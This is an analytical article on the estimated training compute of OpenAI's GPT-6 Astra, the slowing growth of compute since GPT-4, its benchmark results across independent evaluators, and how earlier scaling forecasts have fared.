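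Total parameters remain a poor guide to ability. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many as GPT-3 and about 1.6 times as many as the leaked figure for GPT-4. Its index score of 157.3 in July was the highest of any Chinese model as of mid-August, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 161.1 a week earlier. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1, almost the same as Kimi K3, although Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, cheaper models.

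Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, says that OpenAI trained Astra on a little over 100,000 of his company's GPUs and plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company used the chips for pretraining, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026).

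The number of chips is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. The chips belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would do 10²⁰ operations a second, so the run would take

(9.4 × 10²⁶) / 10²⁰ = 9.4 million seconds, or 109 days.

That is a realistic length for a large training run, but it isn't independent confirmation because Epoch AI may have started from the same number of chips.

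### Slower growth than before

If the estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and 45 times as much as GPT-4. The next table converts each step into yearly growth, using a range for GPT-2 because the sources differ. Transformer compares 10²⁷ FLOP to a million GPT-2 training runs, which implies that GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, while Epoch AI's rule of thumb is 100 times per generation.

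| Step | Years between releases | Increase in training compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.3 | 100 to 300 times | 35 to 85 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 67 times | 4.5 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 3.5 | 45 times | 3.0 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 3,000 times | 3.6 times |

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 overstates how fast the field was moving, because GPT-2 was no longer the largest model when GPT-3 appeared. Even so, OpenAI has not made a comparable jump since. Our World in Data estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by an average factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010, and OpenAI has fallen behind that pace since GPT-4.

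Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a slightly faster trend of 4.6 times a year. If OpenAI's flagship models had followed that trend after GPT-4, Astra would have used about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the estimate. At the earlier rate of a hundredfold increase per generation, a model called GPT-6 would have used about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By that standard, Astra is less than one generation beyond GPT-4.

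This slower growth is roughly what we would expect from the supply of chips. Josh You calculated that training a model 100 times larger every two years requires a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires capacity to grow about fivefold each year, which he thought was ambitious but might be feasible. OpenAI achieved less than a fiftyfold increase in three and a half years.

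### What the extra compute bought

GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at some things and hardly better at others. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier.

| Test (percent) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 |
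| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5 | 39.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9 | 60.3 |

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the failure rate fell from 17% to 2.4%, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. Astra gained little on GPQA because Sol was already close to the maximum. Astra also barely improved on DeepSWE and LifeSciBench, but the same explanation does not apply because it had plenty of room to improve on both.

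OpenAI built that version of ExploitBench from software flaws discovered in the previous three months, so the model was less likely to have seen them in its training text. OpenAI also published new mathematics, which Astra could not have memorised because nobody had found the result before. For more than a decade, the best result had been that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

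Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics, but its 164 on the software engineering version was behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Someone who knew nothing about the training run could also have predicted a score close to 166. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for the day of Astra's release. Progress did not speed up with the largest training run on record. Larger runs may have been necessary to maintain the pace, but the index cannot show what would have happened without them.

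Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, found less improvement overall. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra a score of 61 on the firm's own index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, but Astra needed slightly fewer tokens, so each task cost 75% more. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the cost as $1.67 per task and ranks the model eighth out of 202 in its class. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a second independent evaluator, Vals AI, also found no major advance.

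The two indices disagree mainly because they contain different tests. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests, which do not include FrontierMath or the newest Terminal-Bench. Astra's gains and losses on those nine cancelled out. It scored six points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad exam, and gave a wrong answer far less often when it did not know the right one. It scored lower than Sol on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, and two or three points lower on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents.

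Astra's clearest gain in value for money was in coding. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, it scored two points more than Sol. The two cost about the same to run because Astra used a third as many tokens. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5's score at less than half the cost.

None of these scores shows that the models can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test in which six models attempted real tasks from the organisation's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which by then led Epoch AI's index.

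### Why the effect of pretraining cannot be isolated

OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the model's gains should not be credited to its 100,000 chips alone. Reinforcement learning, the main method behind reasoning models, rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also says it trained Astra specifically for professional software and office work. That training may explain the jump on tests such as AutomationBench better than pretraining does.

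The design of the network may have changed too. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped". A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers more than once, so it does more computation per token without more parameters. If the description is right, the formula 6ND would understate Astra's training compute, and part of the model's improvement might come from the loop.

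Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models. In 2025, Epoch AI asked whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller model trained on text the large one generates. The same question applies when one model supervises another's training. There is no agreed answer, and the choice could change a model's compute total considerably.

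Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into training GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't say how much more Astra used. Sol may also have had more reasoning training relative to its size than Astra did.

Researchers could settle the matter by training two models on the same kind of text, giving them the same later training, and varying only the pretraining compute. Brown and colleagues did something close to this in 2020 with eight models. OpenAI's launch page for Astra doesn't include the model's parameter count, its training compute, or its scores from before reinforcement learning.

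The effect of later training is easier to measure than that of pretraining, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show. GPT-4.5 may still be the best recent evidence on pretraining. It scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and neither model had reasoning training. But GPT-4.5 also had two more years of improvements in methods and training text, so the 11 points don't measure the effect of scale alone.

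### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI correctly predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest ever, so no outside estimate is needed to confirm this.

Erdil's forecasts are harder to score because they concern parameter counts, which the leading American companies do not publish. In December 2024 he gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The three large models of 2026 with a stated or reported size all have more than GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion parameters. But people are more likely to report a model's size if it is very large, so these three are not a fair sample. The sizes of GPT-5, Astra and the Claude Fable models remain unknown.

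Prices are weak evidence that Erdil was right about the direction. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4. By Erdil's method, a price that high on much better hardware suggests a large model, though it could also reflect a high profit margin.

Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that. Those three years are not over, whether counted from his article or from the arrival of the next generation. A model with 10 trillion parameters would be about 5.6 times the size of GPT-4, so the reports of 2026 fit his forecast if GPT-4 is the baseline. If the baseline is one of the new models, the largest model could reach many tens of trillions of parameters without contradicting the forecast.

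Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Transformer, and possibly You as well, doubted claims that xAI had already done one, noting that other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came within 6% of that threshold, according to the best estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that estimate includes reinforcement learning, pretraining alone used less.

With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast narrowly holds. Estimates for models with undisclosed compute are often wrong by far more than 6%, so Astra may have passed 10²⁷. Josh You was more clearly wrong about the hardware. He expected such a run to need at least 200,000 chips, but OpenAI came close to that scale of training with a little over half as many, because each Blackwell chip performs about two and a half times as much computation as an H100.
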